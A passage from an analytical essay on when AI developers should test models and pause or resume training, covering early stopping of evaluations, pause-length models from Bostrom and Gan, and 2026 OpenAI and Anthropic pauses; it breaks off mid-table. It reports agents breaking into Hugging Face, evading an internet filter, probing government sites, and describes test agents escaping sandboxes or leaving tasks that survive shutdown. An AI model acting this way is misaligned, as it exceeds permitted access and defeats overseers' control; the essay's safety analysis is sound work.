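Bostrom ties his tests to progress in safety, while Anthropic's 2023 policy tied them to increases in computing power. Both are better guides to when to test than the calendar alone, because a result becomes less informative as the model changes.

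Suppose that each further step in training has a 1% chance of turning a safe model into a dangerous one. After a clean result, the risk is 2.4%. It rises to 3.4% after one step and 4.4% after two. A third step would raise it to 5.3%, above the break-even level, so the developer should test again first. If that test is clean, the risk falls to 1.0%, and the developer can take three more steps before the next test. If each step had a 2% chance of introducing a danger, the developer could take only one step after the first clean result before testing again.

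The number of tests needed also depends on the stakes. In the earlier speed-limit example, the break-even risk was 17% for use by a few staff, 4.8% for release to customers and 1.0% for publishing the weights. With a 10% prior, the developer could start internal use without a test, run one test before giving customers access, and run a second, independent test before publishing the weights. Two clean results would bring the risk down to 0.5%.

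That is the latest the tests could be run, but running them earlier would be better. Testing before internal use, where the possible loss is 5, would raise the expected value of that stage from 0.40 to 0.71, and if the model stayed the same, the result would also count towards release. Testing early protects more stages, but testing late gives a more accurate picture of the model customers will use. A developer that can run only one thorough test should usually run it after the last big change to the model and before the first irreversible step.

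The developer should also keep at least one test out of training so that it can still measure alignment afterwards. If it runs the same test at every stage and trains away whatever problems it finds, the model may gradually learn to pass that test, and a clean result at release would then mean little. The Alignment Forum essay recommends saving the test for the end. A reply to it, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some tests are more useful in training and others are more useful if held back.

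### Ending a test early

Each test in the sequence may consist of thousands of trials. The UK AI Security Institute has released a tool, optstop, that stops the trials once the estimate is precise enough. Pilditch, who developed the method there, contrasts it with Wald's test, which stops once the evidence favours one conclusion strongly enough.

By default, optstop calculates a range that has a 97% probability of containing the model's true success rate, and stops when the range is narrower than a chosen width. It can also stop if the range has stopped shrinking. Pilditch tried it with a width of five percentage points on nine combinations of scoring method and difficulty, each with about 2,000 planned trials. Optstop would have skipped between 57% and 97% of those trials. The average score changed by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest change was 0.022.

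Continuous scoring saved more trials than pass-or-fail scoring because each answer provides more information. With pass-or-fail scoring, optstop saved 59% to 84% of the planned trials, and with continuous scoring it saved 93% to 97%.

Early stopping is riskiest when successes are rare. A model that helps build a weapon once in 100 attempts may fail the first 50, and the estimate will then be zero and look precise. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop treats the estimate's uncertainty range as five times as wide, so it collects more data. Pilditch tested this with simulated results in which the actual success rate was 0.65%. Without the safeguard, sampling stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%. With it, sampling continued to 910 trials and the estimate was 0.8%.

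This safeguard needs more testing before anyone relies on it for dangerous capabilities. It never activated in the nine main trials, where the lowest success rate was about 5%. In the simulation, it was set to activate at success rates below 10% instead of the usual 1%. One early estimate was 2.7%, so at the usual setting the safeguard might not have activated in time.

The safeguard adds trials when the success rate is near 0% but not when it is near 100%, so evaluators should count harmful answers as successes, rather than refusals. If they count refusals, a model that refuses 99.5% of harmful requests gets no extra trials, even though evaluators are looking for the other 0.5%.

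A precise estimate may also fail to settle the decision. If the limit is a 5% rate of harmful answers, a range of 3% to 7% is narrow enough for optstop to stop but doesn't show which side of the limit the model is on. A range of 40% to 60% is too wide for optstop to stop, but it does show that the model has exceeded the limit. A developer that uses the tool for a pause decision should keep sampling until the range is entirely on one side of the limit, or treat the result as undecided.

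AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests trying the tool on completed evaluations first, then in a "shadow mode", in which the evaluation runs in full while the tool records when it would have stopped. For tests that could trigger a pause, shadow mode would show how often early stopping would have missed a rare success. It wouldn't save any trials, but the trials saved by stopping routine tests early could be used for more attempts at the dangerous tasks.

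### When testing is itself dangerous

The tests discussed so far take only time and money, but some tests of AI agents can also cause the harm they are meant to detect. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, points out that an agent under test can retry, write itself new tools, delegate work to other agents and search for routes that the testers didn't foresee. If it can't solve the task inside the test environment, it may try to finish it using the real internet.

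Repeated attempts make even unlikely escapes a concern. If each attempt has a 1% chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts in a test succeeds is 39%. Evaluators may also switch off some safeguards to see behaviour those safeguards would have prevented. Lu recommends keeping separate protections outside whatever evaluators are testing.

Lu notes that evaluations can harm organisations that did not train, test or host the model. The paper cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. Evaluation incidents that year also revealed badly configured networks, unclear permissions and a failure to stop or report what was happening.

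Stopping the agent may not end the danger, because the agent may already have started another program, scheduled a task or handed work to a second agent. Lu describes a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so shutting down the agent would trigger the task. If the agent has already changed another organisation's system or sent data outside, the testers may be unable to undo it.

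This hazard belongs in the plan as a cost of each test. If a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing the full loss of 20 during a test, then at a 10% prior the expected loss is:

10% × 1% × 20 = 0.02

That is about equal to the loss from a two-week delay. After one alarm, however, the risk is 47% and the same test has an expected loss of 0.09. An alarm therefore makes the next test more hazardous just when the developer most wants to run it. To bring the expected loss back to 0.02, the developer would have to cut the chance of an escape from 1% to about 0.2% before testing again.

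## Deciding how long a pause should last

A pause gives a developer time to find out whether its model is dangerous and to make it safer. Safety work can keep reducing the risk for years, usually by less and less, so the developer has to decide when the benefit of another month no longer justifies the delay.

### When to stop waiting

Suppose that launching a powerful AI system would kill everyone with probability P, and that safety work reduces P by a fraction g each year. Meanwhile, people die of other causes at a rate of m a year, and anyone who dies before the launch misses its benefits. One more year of waiting removes g × P of the launch risk. It also exposes each person to a chance m of losing the 1 − P chance they already had of a successful launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as:

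g × P > m × (1 − P)

The developer should therefore stop waiting when P has fallen to:

m / (m + g)

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, studied this trade-off with human extinction from other causes as the danger of waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* applies it to the deaths of people now alive. Bostrom's average person has 40 years left, so m is 1/40, or 2.5% a year. If g is 20% a year, the developer should launch when the risk reaches 2.5 / 22.5, or 11%. Starting from a risk of 50%, that takes:

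ln(50% / 11.1%) / 0.20 = 7.5 years

g is a continuous rate, like continuously compounded interest, so a rate of 20% cuts the risk by about 18% over a year. The table lists results for other rates.

| Rate of safety progress (g) | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 56% | None | None | 18 years |
| 5% a year | 33% | None | 8.1 years | 18 years |
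| 10% a year | 20% | None | 9.2 years | 14 years |
| 20% a year | 11% | 2.9 years | 7.5 years | 9.9 years |
| 50% a year | 4.8% | 2.9 years | 4.7 years | 5.6 years |

From a starting risk of 50%, the longest wait in the table comes when safety progress is 10% a year. The wait is shorter with faster progress because the work is done sooner, and shorter with slower progress because too many people would die for each small gain in safety. The rule therefore allows a higher risk when safety research is going badly, and with no progress at all, Bostrom's full formula gives his 97% cut-off again.

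The length of the pause also depends heavily on which deaths count against waiting. In Binder's example, the deployment risk falls by 10% a year and the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year. Under the rule, launch comes when the deployment risk has fallen to about 1%, which takes 39 years from a starting risk of 50%. Bostrom counts ordinary deaths, at 2.5% a year, which is 25 times Binder's background rate. With the same rule, starting risk and rate of safety progress, launch then comes after nine years, at a risk of 20%.

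A company can apply the same reasoning to its own gains and losses. In the running example, going on at a risk of p is worth 1 − 21p, and each month of waiting causes a loss of 0.05. If safety work removes a fraction g of the risk each month, the developer should stop waiting when p falls to:

0.05 / (21 × g)

With g at 20% a month, this is 1.2%, a quarter of the break-even risk. The risk takes about 10.6 months to fall that far from 10%. If the developer resumed as soon as the risk reached 4.8%, after less than four months, resuming would be worth nothing and the wait would have been wasted. When safety work is still reducing the risk quickly, ending a pause at the break-even risk is too early.

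The pause may also not be worth starting. Waiting 10.6 months in this case gains 0.75 from the step and loses 0.53 from the delay, for a net gain of 0.22. If safety work removed only 10% of the risk each month, the best time to resume would be after 14 months, when the step would be worth 0.50 but the delay would have caused a loss of 0.72. The developer should then give up the step at the start, provided that doing so ends the monthly loss.

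Testing and safety work can substitute for each other. A clean result on the example's test immediately lowers the risk from 10% to 2.4%. If safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 20% a month, the developer then needs to pause for 3.5 more months instead of 10.6. If the rate is 10% a month, the developer can resume almost immediately.

### What the simple rule leaves out

Unlike the simple rule, Bostrom's formula includes the years that people live before the launch and the deaths that would still happen after a successful launch. It also treats 20% as the actual cut in risk over a year, and gives a launch risk of 9.8% after 7.3 years. These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about g.

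Valuing the present more than the future can lengthen or shorten the wait. With a discount rate of 3% a year, Bostrom's formula gives 7.8 years instead of 7.3, because centuries of extra life count for less while the risk of dying soon still counts almost fully. But if life after the launch would be twice as good as life now, the same discount rate shortens the wait to 5.6 years, because people then lose more by waiting for the improvement.

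The danger of waiting can change too. Bostrom thinks AI just short of the final system might make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make biological weapons or by raising the stakes enough to start a war. If the death rate doubled to 5% a year, the wait under the simple rule would fall from 7.5 years to 4.6. Better medicine would lengthen the wait. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it would change his recommendation more than most of the factors he models in detail.

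The rule also takes g as given, but g depends on what the company does during the pause. If the company stops training and assigns its researchers to other products, the risk may hardly fall. g is also unlikely to stay constant, since researchers may learn much more once they can study the dangerous system itself.

### The case for a short pause late in development

Bostrom's "multiphase" model divides safety progress into stages. Before the system exists, researchers can only study weaker models and develop methods that they hope will carry over, so progress is moderate. Once the system exists, they can examine it, run it under restrictions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year. By then the easier problems have been solved, so progress returns to roughly its earlier rate for several years and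 then becomes very slow.

The timing rule shows why this pattern favours a short pause. Suppose, for illustration, that safety work roughly halves the risk in the first four months, cuts it by another 39% over the following year, and then by only about 5% a year. With m at 2.5%, the stopping level is about 1% during the first four months, 5% during the next year and 33% after that.

| Risk when the system first exists | Best pause | Risk at launch |
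|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1% |
| 5% | 4 months | 2.6% |
| 20% | 16 months | 6.2% |
| 50% | 16 months | 16% |
| 80% | 16 months | 25% |

Three very different starting risks lead to the same pause because the stopping level jumps from 5% to 33% when the fast progress ends. If progress had been 5% a year throughout, a developer starting from 50% would have waited eight years and launched at 33%. With the fast early progress, it waits 16 months and launches at half that risk. The best pauses in Bostrom's scenarios also often last months or a few years.

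In some of those scenarios, reaching the dangerous system sooner is even worthwhile, because it lets researchers begin the most productive work earlier. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He also has practical reasons for preferring a late pause. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. A long pause may push the work into secrecy or to less careful developers. A company that uses up its lead to take extra precautions avoids many of these problems, because its pause doesn't need a regulator and ends when a competitor catches up.

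The main objection is that the burst of progress is an assumption. Bostrom gives plausible reasons for it, but nobody has seen how quickly researchers could make such a system safe. A developer that hurries towards the system will have given up years of preparation for little gain if the burst doesn't come.

Keeping the system for study can also be dangerous, because someone might steal it or it might escape. These risks count against waiting. If they add 2% a month, m rises from 2.5% to about 26% a year, and the stopping level during the second stage rises from 5% to 35%. In the table, the developer that started at 50% would then stop after the first four months, at a risk of 26%.

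A late pause also comes when stopping is hardest. Bostrom puts the leading developer's advantage at "a small number of months", which would cover the first stage of rapid progress but probably not the year after it. The developer must also recognise when to pause. If capabilities grow gradually, nobody may be sure that the dangerous system has arrived until well after it has.

### A limit on risk together with a limit on delay

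Bostrom's models place the AI risk at launch. In Gan's model, the risk builds up over time, partly from operating the current AI system and partly from advancing to a stronger one. A pause stops the risk of advancing but not the risk of operating, so it reduces the total risk only if the company learns something or later moves through the dangerous levels faster.

Gan's scenario covers the period that the AI Futures Project places between fully automated coding and AI that outperforms top experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The company gives 50% of its computing power to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Safety research builds up knowledge that protects every later model. At the usual 5%, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger.

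The overall probability of catastrophe is 75%, and three-quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. The hazard rate starts below 0.5% a month. By the last month, it is so high that a full month at that rate would carry a 70% chance of catastrophe.

Gan then requires the company to keep two promises. First, the hazard must never exceed a ceiling of 4.9% a month, which is about 1.6% for each of three companies and close to the monthly cap that the AI Futures Project proposed. Second, the company must reach every level of capability within 12 months of when it would have done so at full speed, because a rival could otherwise overtake it. At full speed, the company would exceed the ceiling from month 13.

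One plan that can keep both promises is to learn first and catch up later:

1. For 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and makes no stronger model.
2. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat the full-speed research programme with 12.5% of the total instead of 50%.
3. It puts the other 87.5% into safety research until it finishes, at month 30.

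At full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under this plan, it is 2% if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, and 8% if research is only 69% as productive, the lowest level at which the plan keeps the hazard below the ceiling.

In exchange for this safety, customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, the company could learn for 7.5 months and keep serving customers while it caught up. The probability of catastrophe would again be 8%, but customers would lose only 4.1% of the five-year value.

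### The value of an extra month

Gan also calculates how much an extra month of pause is worth at each point. If the company later resumes the path it would have followed anyway, the value is:

safety knowledge gained × danger still ahead − danger of operating the current model for another month

At the start, when the current model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead, this is:

0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117

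An extra month at the start removes about 8% of the total hazard of 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% probability of catastrophe. An extra month helps less as the company advances, because the current model becomes more dangerous and there is less danger ahead for new knowledge to reduce. From month 15.9 of the 18 onward, an extra month makes a catastrophe more likely.

This date depends only slightly on what the company does during the pause. Pausing helps until month 16.7 if the company transfers its capability research to safety, and until month 14.8 if it gives all its computing power to customers, which halves its usual rate of learning.

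These dates depend on Gan's assumption that the danger ends when the company finishes at month 18. If the final system stayed dangerous, knowledge gained in the last weeks would still protect people afterwards, and a late pause could be worthwhile. Bostrom's pause begins roughly when Gan's period ends, so the two papers' conclusions about late pauses are closer than they appear from the numbers.

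Gan and Bostrom disagree about whether safety research should wait for stronger models. In Gan's main scenario, the best time to start a 12-month pause is immediately, which lowers the probability of catastrophe to 15%. He then assumes that safety research becomes more productive as models improve, as Bostrom expects, and that some early knowledge becomes useless for later models.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk at the best start |
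|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

A much later start is best only when both changes apply, and even then it lowers the risk by three percentage points. Waiting for better research tools leaves the models before the pause less well protected, and in most of these cases that loss cancels the gain from the better tools.

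Bostrom warns that computing power built up during a pause could cause a sudden and more dangerous jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. In Gan's model, however, catching up quickly makes the company safer because it spends less time with each dangerous AI model. Even if the company learned nothing during a 12-month pause at the start, the pause would lower the probability of catastrophe by almost five percentage points. A similar pause after month 12.8 would raise it. The benefit depends on assuming that a fast advance is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size. If people need time to notice and fix problems, Bostrom's worry is more realistic.

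Gan's paper is a preprint, and none of its percentages is a forecast. He took the 18 months, the 75% and the year of permitted delay from the AI Futures Project's judgements. He derived the productivity of safety research, 8.3% a month, from the group's guess that regulation could lower the risk to about 40%, which he treated as the effect of a 12-month pause. His model therefore can't show that a year's pause would work, because he assumed that it would. It is more useful for showing what else would have to be true if such a pause did work.

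A company might also reduce the risk without pausing at all. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion preprint, analyzes shifting computing power from customers to safety research while leaving the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Under the same assumptions, the risk falls from 75% to 51%, and customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months.

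### Ending on a date

The simplest condition for ending a pause is a date, as in the 2023 open letter's call for a pause of at least six months. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has kept to the date, and rivals may be more willing to join a pause if they know when it will end.

But the model may be no safer on the chosen date than it was before the pause. In the running example, a six-month pause brings the risk from 10% to below the break-even level only if safety work removes at least 12% of the remaining risk each month. At 5% a month, the developer would resume with a risk of 7.4%. A company that dislikes the pause can also wait for it to end without doing any safety work.

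Ending a pause on a set date fixes the delay but leaves the risk uncertain, whereas a limit on risk leaves the delay uncertain, as Gan points out. The table shows how both rules perform if safety research is less productive than he assumes. The middle column applies his formula to a 12-month pause at the start, keeping the full-speed risk at 75%.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk after a 12-month pause | Delay if the company has to stay below the ceiling |
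|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 40% | 12 months |
| Half as high | 57% | 25 months |
| A quarter as high | 67% | 52 months |

### Ending when there is enough evidence

If the pause ends only when the evidence meets a standard, the developer can't resume just because time has passed. But the evidence may take years to arrive, or never arrive. In the running example, a standard of 4.8% would keep the developer paused forever if the tests couldn't detect half of the dangerous models.

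Waiting longer can also increase the total danger if the company keeps running its existing models. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, a company that slows down to stay below his monthly limit on risk takes 25 months longer than it would at full speed, and its probability of catastrophe is 6.6 percentage points higher. The company never exceeds the limit, but it spends so long just below it that the danger accumulates.

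Bostrom describes how such a pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Each time the launch date approaches, the danger is immediate and the benefits are distant, so the decision-makers postpone the launch again. If the decision-makers are always healthy and not very old, each successive group may have good personal reasons to wait. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but not if one company or international body controls the timing.

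When developers compete, the more likely failure is that they lower the standard. A developer losing customers every month may choose an easier test or train the model to pass the existing one. Bostrom also doubts that regulators could define sensible safety criteria precisely enough, although he thinks allowing a launch that met such criteria might in theory be better than a ban.

### Ending on a date unless evidence is lacking

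A developer can combine a fixed date with a condition by resuming on that date only if it has the required evidence. Anthropic attached a condition of this kind when it postponed pretraining its next model to January. Setting a date forces the developer to review the pause.

Combining a date with an evidence requirement fails if nobody has decided what happens when the date arrives and the evidence is missing. If the developer extends the pause at every review, the date has no effect and the pause may never end. If staff, investors and customers have already planned around the date, the developer will be under pressure to accept whatever evidence it has. A vague condition such as "unless serious concerns remain" makes this easy, because the developer can treat an unfinished test as if it had raised no concerns.

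A limit on extensions keeps a pause from continuing indefinitely. Suppose safety work in the running example is equally likely to remove 40% or 5% of the risk each month, and the developer will learn which by measuring the risk after four months. As before, each month of waiting causes a loss of 0.05 until the developer resumes or gives up the step.

| Rule | If safety work is fast | If safety work is slow | Average |
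|---|---|---|---|
| Resume after 4 months whatever happens | +0.38 | −0.92 | −0.27 |
| Resume whenever the risk reaches 2% | +0.38 | −1.03 | −0.33 |
| Resume after 4 months if the risk is about 2%, otherwise give up the step | +0.38 | −0.20 | +0.09 |

All three rules give the same result when safety work is fast. When it is slow, a developer with a fixed date resumes at a risk of 8.2%, and one that insists on a risk of 2% waits 32 months for a step that no longer justifies the delay. Only the rule that allows the developer to give up has a positive value on average. A developer that gives up the step could still continue the project by starting again with a different design.

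The rule still depends on an honest measurement of the risk at four months, and on the developer being able to stay paused that long. If one company pauses alone, a competitor may catch up and cause it to resume before the planned date arrives or the evidence justifies it. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle.

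## How OpenAI and Anthropic decided their pauses in 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI halted training twice and abandoned a planned release, and Anthropic postponed training its next model. In every case the company judged its own evidence, and the conditions it announced for going ahead contained no numbers.

### OpenAI's August hold

OpenAI first paused because its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test in July and because it decided on 7 August that Astra, its next model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, while it strengthened its research systems and had people attack them. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller runs helped to "establish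 more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

That "while" could mean that the run would wait until the evidence was good enough, or only that it would wait as long as the smaller runs took. OpenAI announced the hold on 18 August and restarted the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Ten days without warning signs are weak evidence of safety. If a dangerous model had a 10% chance of showing such signs each month, ten days without them would lower the probability that the model is dangerous only from 10% to 9.7%. The case for restarting therefore had to rest on the smaller runs and the new safeguards. Without a stated standard, outsiders can't tell how good those results had to be, or whether worse ones would have prolonged the hold.

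OpenAI did adopt a precise rule for individual tasks. Automated monitors watch a model's internal activity as it writes, and the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If an alert suggests a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

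The company also restarted work piece by piece. After the Hugging Face attack, it had stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters on any task that could execute code or reach the internet. It then assessed these tasks one at a time and prioritized moving safety research into the more secure systems. With this approach, a developer can resume safety research before work that adds risk.

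### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

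OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A developer can meet that condition by building something new, even if no one has shown that it works. As thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI was publishing measurements of GPT-6.2 and of a stronger internal model by late November. Its development had clearly progressed, but those measurements don't show when training restarted or what evidence the company had accepted.

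Also in September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Withholding the model protects the public from misuse by customers, but not from what the model does while staff use it.

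### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejected a full stop in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* but argued for slowing down enough to develop AI safely. In a paragraph quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he explained that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January because it wanted better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. No incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

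Mathur says the company is using the time to move more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, in addition to the dozens it had already moved. It has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

These figures measure effort and don't show how much risk is left. The 18,000 repairs could cover nearly all of the problems or a small share of them. One way to find out is to have a second team search independently. If it found 1,000 problems, and 900 were already on the list, the first search would have caught about 90% of the total, missing about 2,000 of roughly 20,000 problems.

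A small reduction in risk would justify the delay. At the running example's monthly loss of 0.05, a six-week delay loses about 0.07. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.21, so the work done during the delay would need to lower it by at least a third of a point.

Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during its pause, and Amodei expects that work to make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. But it had released two updated models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes.

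The table compares the four decisions, with the company as judge in each.

| Decision | Trigger | Default | Evidence needed to go on | What happened | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI holds its largest run (August) | Hugging Face attack and signs of critical cyber capability | Hold, with smaller runs | "More evidence of alignment" | Restarted on 28 August | Two-sided, without stated limits |
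| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models (September) | An agent evaded an internet filter | Go on until the incident, then pause | Confidence in additional safeguards | Newer models by November | Adverse-only to start, favourable-evidence to end |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Worse results in safety tests | Release in October | A better balance between capability and unauthorised behaviour | No October release | Adverse-only |
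| Anthropic delays pretraining (November) | A higher internal standard, with no incident | Hold | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment | On hold until at least January | Favourable-evidence |

### Why such rules are hard to keep when rivals continue

A company that pauses alone takes all the losses from the pause, while everyone shares the added safety. In an example with two rival companies, one that pauses alone loses 0.4 in business to its rival, while a joint pause loses each company 0.1 in delayed sales. Each company that continues development raises the chance of a disaster by 5 percentage points, and each company would lose 5 in a disaster. The table shows what one company can expect.

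| | Rival pauses | Rival goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | −0.10 | −0.65 |
| Go on | +0.15 | −0.50 |

Each company does better by continuing development, whatever its rival does. Both therefore continue and get −0.50 each, although they would prefer the −0.10 each would get if both paused.

Competition was close in 2026. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its September pause as having a "real competitive cost" and said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed similar standards.

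A company can also have an unselfish reason not to stop. In a discussion of Anthropic's delay, RogerDearnaley, a user of the online forum LessWrong, imagined a company that expects an 80% chance of things going well if it builds advanced AI quickly itself, and a 60% chance if a rival does. By stopping, it would raise the risk of disaster from 20% to 40%.

The same figures can still justify a short delay. If six weeks' delay carries a 10% chance of losing the lead to the rival, the company has to cut its own risk from 20% to below 17.8% for the delay to be worthwhile:

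0.9 × 17.8% + 0.1 × 40% = 20%

If a company gives itself an 80% chance of a good outcome and its rival 60%, a full stop with a 50% chance of losing the lead to that rival would not lower the overall risk, even if it cut the company's own risk to zero. This explains how a company can consistently reject a full stop and accept a six-week pause. The weakness of the argument is that every company may believe it is the careful one. If two companies each give themselves 80% and the other 60%, neither will stop.

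### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic had already rewritten its rule because of competition. Its 2023 policy required it to stop training if a model reached a danger threshold before the protections were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy centres on safety roadmaps and risk reports.

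The argument for the change is that if a company pauses without a lead over its competitors, a less careful company may get ahead. METR's 2023 escape clause had allowed for this situation, but only if the developer was open about the danger.

One criticism is that the condition will rarely be met. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that pauses only when it has a significant lead may hardly ever have to pause. Another criticism is that a commitment is of little use if the company can change it when keeping it becomes expensive. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* raised this concern in May 2025. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level, including the tests that would warn that a model was approaching it, before training a model at the third. It then released Claude Opus 4 with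 third-level protections without having published those tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy defined the capability thresholds for level four.

Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. The new policy therefore still allows voluntary pauses, but they now depend more on the judgement of whoever runs the company.

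### Stopping together

If pausing alone is too expensive, companies could agree to pause together. Alaga and Schuett proposed a way to do this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023):

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work.
3. Other developers learn of the danger and pause related work too.
4. They analyse the capability and put protections in place.
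5. They resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

"Coordinated Pausing", a 2023 paper, describes four versions of a scheme in which AI developers pause some work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. In the loosest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the others, developers make an agreement, hire a single auditor to test everyone's models, or have a legal duty to test and pause.

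In the two-company example, a joint pause is better for both, but each can gain 0.25 by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it. A penalty above 0.25 would remove that incentive if inspectors caught every violation. If they caught only half, the penalty would have to exceed 0.50. A voluntary agreement with weak inspection is therefore likely to fail even if both companies want it to work.

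False alarms also become more disruptive. If five companies each run the running example's test on a safe model, there is a 41% chance that a false alarm stops all of them. Requiring a second, independent alarm would reduce this chance to about 5%, but it would raise the share of dangerous models that don't trigger a pause from 20% to 36%. Developers would also have to agree beforehand on which work counts as related, since one company's failed test may reveal a fault that other companies' models don't have.

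Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break it. Alaga and Schuett treated this as a central difficulty. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that companies didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start giving the public more assurance, according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. His claim is easier to accept for independent audits than for an agreement on when to stop. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted in October that OpenAI would find out how hard it was to get every frontier developer to agree.

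### Safety cases before training

In the same September statement, Altman said that OpenAI had begun writing safety cases before reinforcement learning runs that it expected to make a model much more capable. He argued that older policies, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, had focused on the release of finished models and paid too little attention to their development. He went further at the United Nations Security Council that month, saying that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it would remain under human control, as The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports.

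If OpenAI applied this strictly, a large run would have to wait for evidence of safety, even if no test had found a problem. Waiting would then have been the default in August, when the company acted only after an attack and a warning about Astra. But Altman also said that "pacing" did not mean stopping, and a safety case can delay a run only if someone is willing to reject the case.

The AI Futures Project doubts that evaluation-based pause rules are the right tool for now. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputed judgements about whether a model is safe enough. He still wants governments to be able to block dangerous training, because he trusts companies even less than governments to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. He would rather set the pace by capping the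 computing power companies can use for AI research.

### Limits based on prediction

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure on 22 November. He wants developers to agree on limits they won't cross until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone" (bdnews24, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). His example of a milestone is a successor to the tools that look for bad intentions in a model's written reasoning.

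The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text or code it hasn't seen. The log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower score means better prediction.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's scores on its internal code. The last column converts each score into a typical probability (a geometric average), assuming natural logarithms.

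| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
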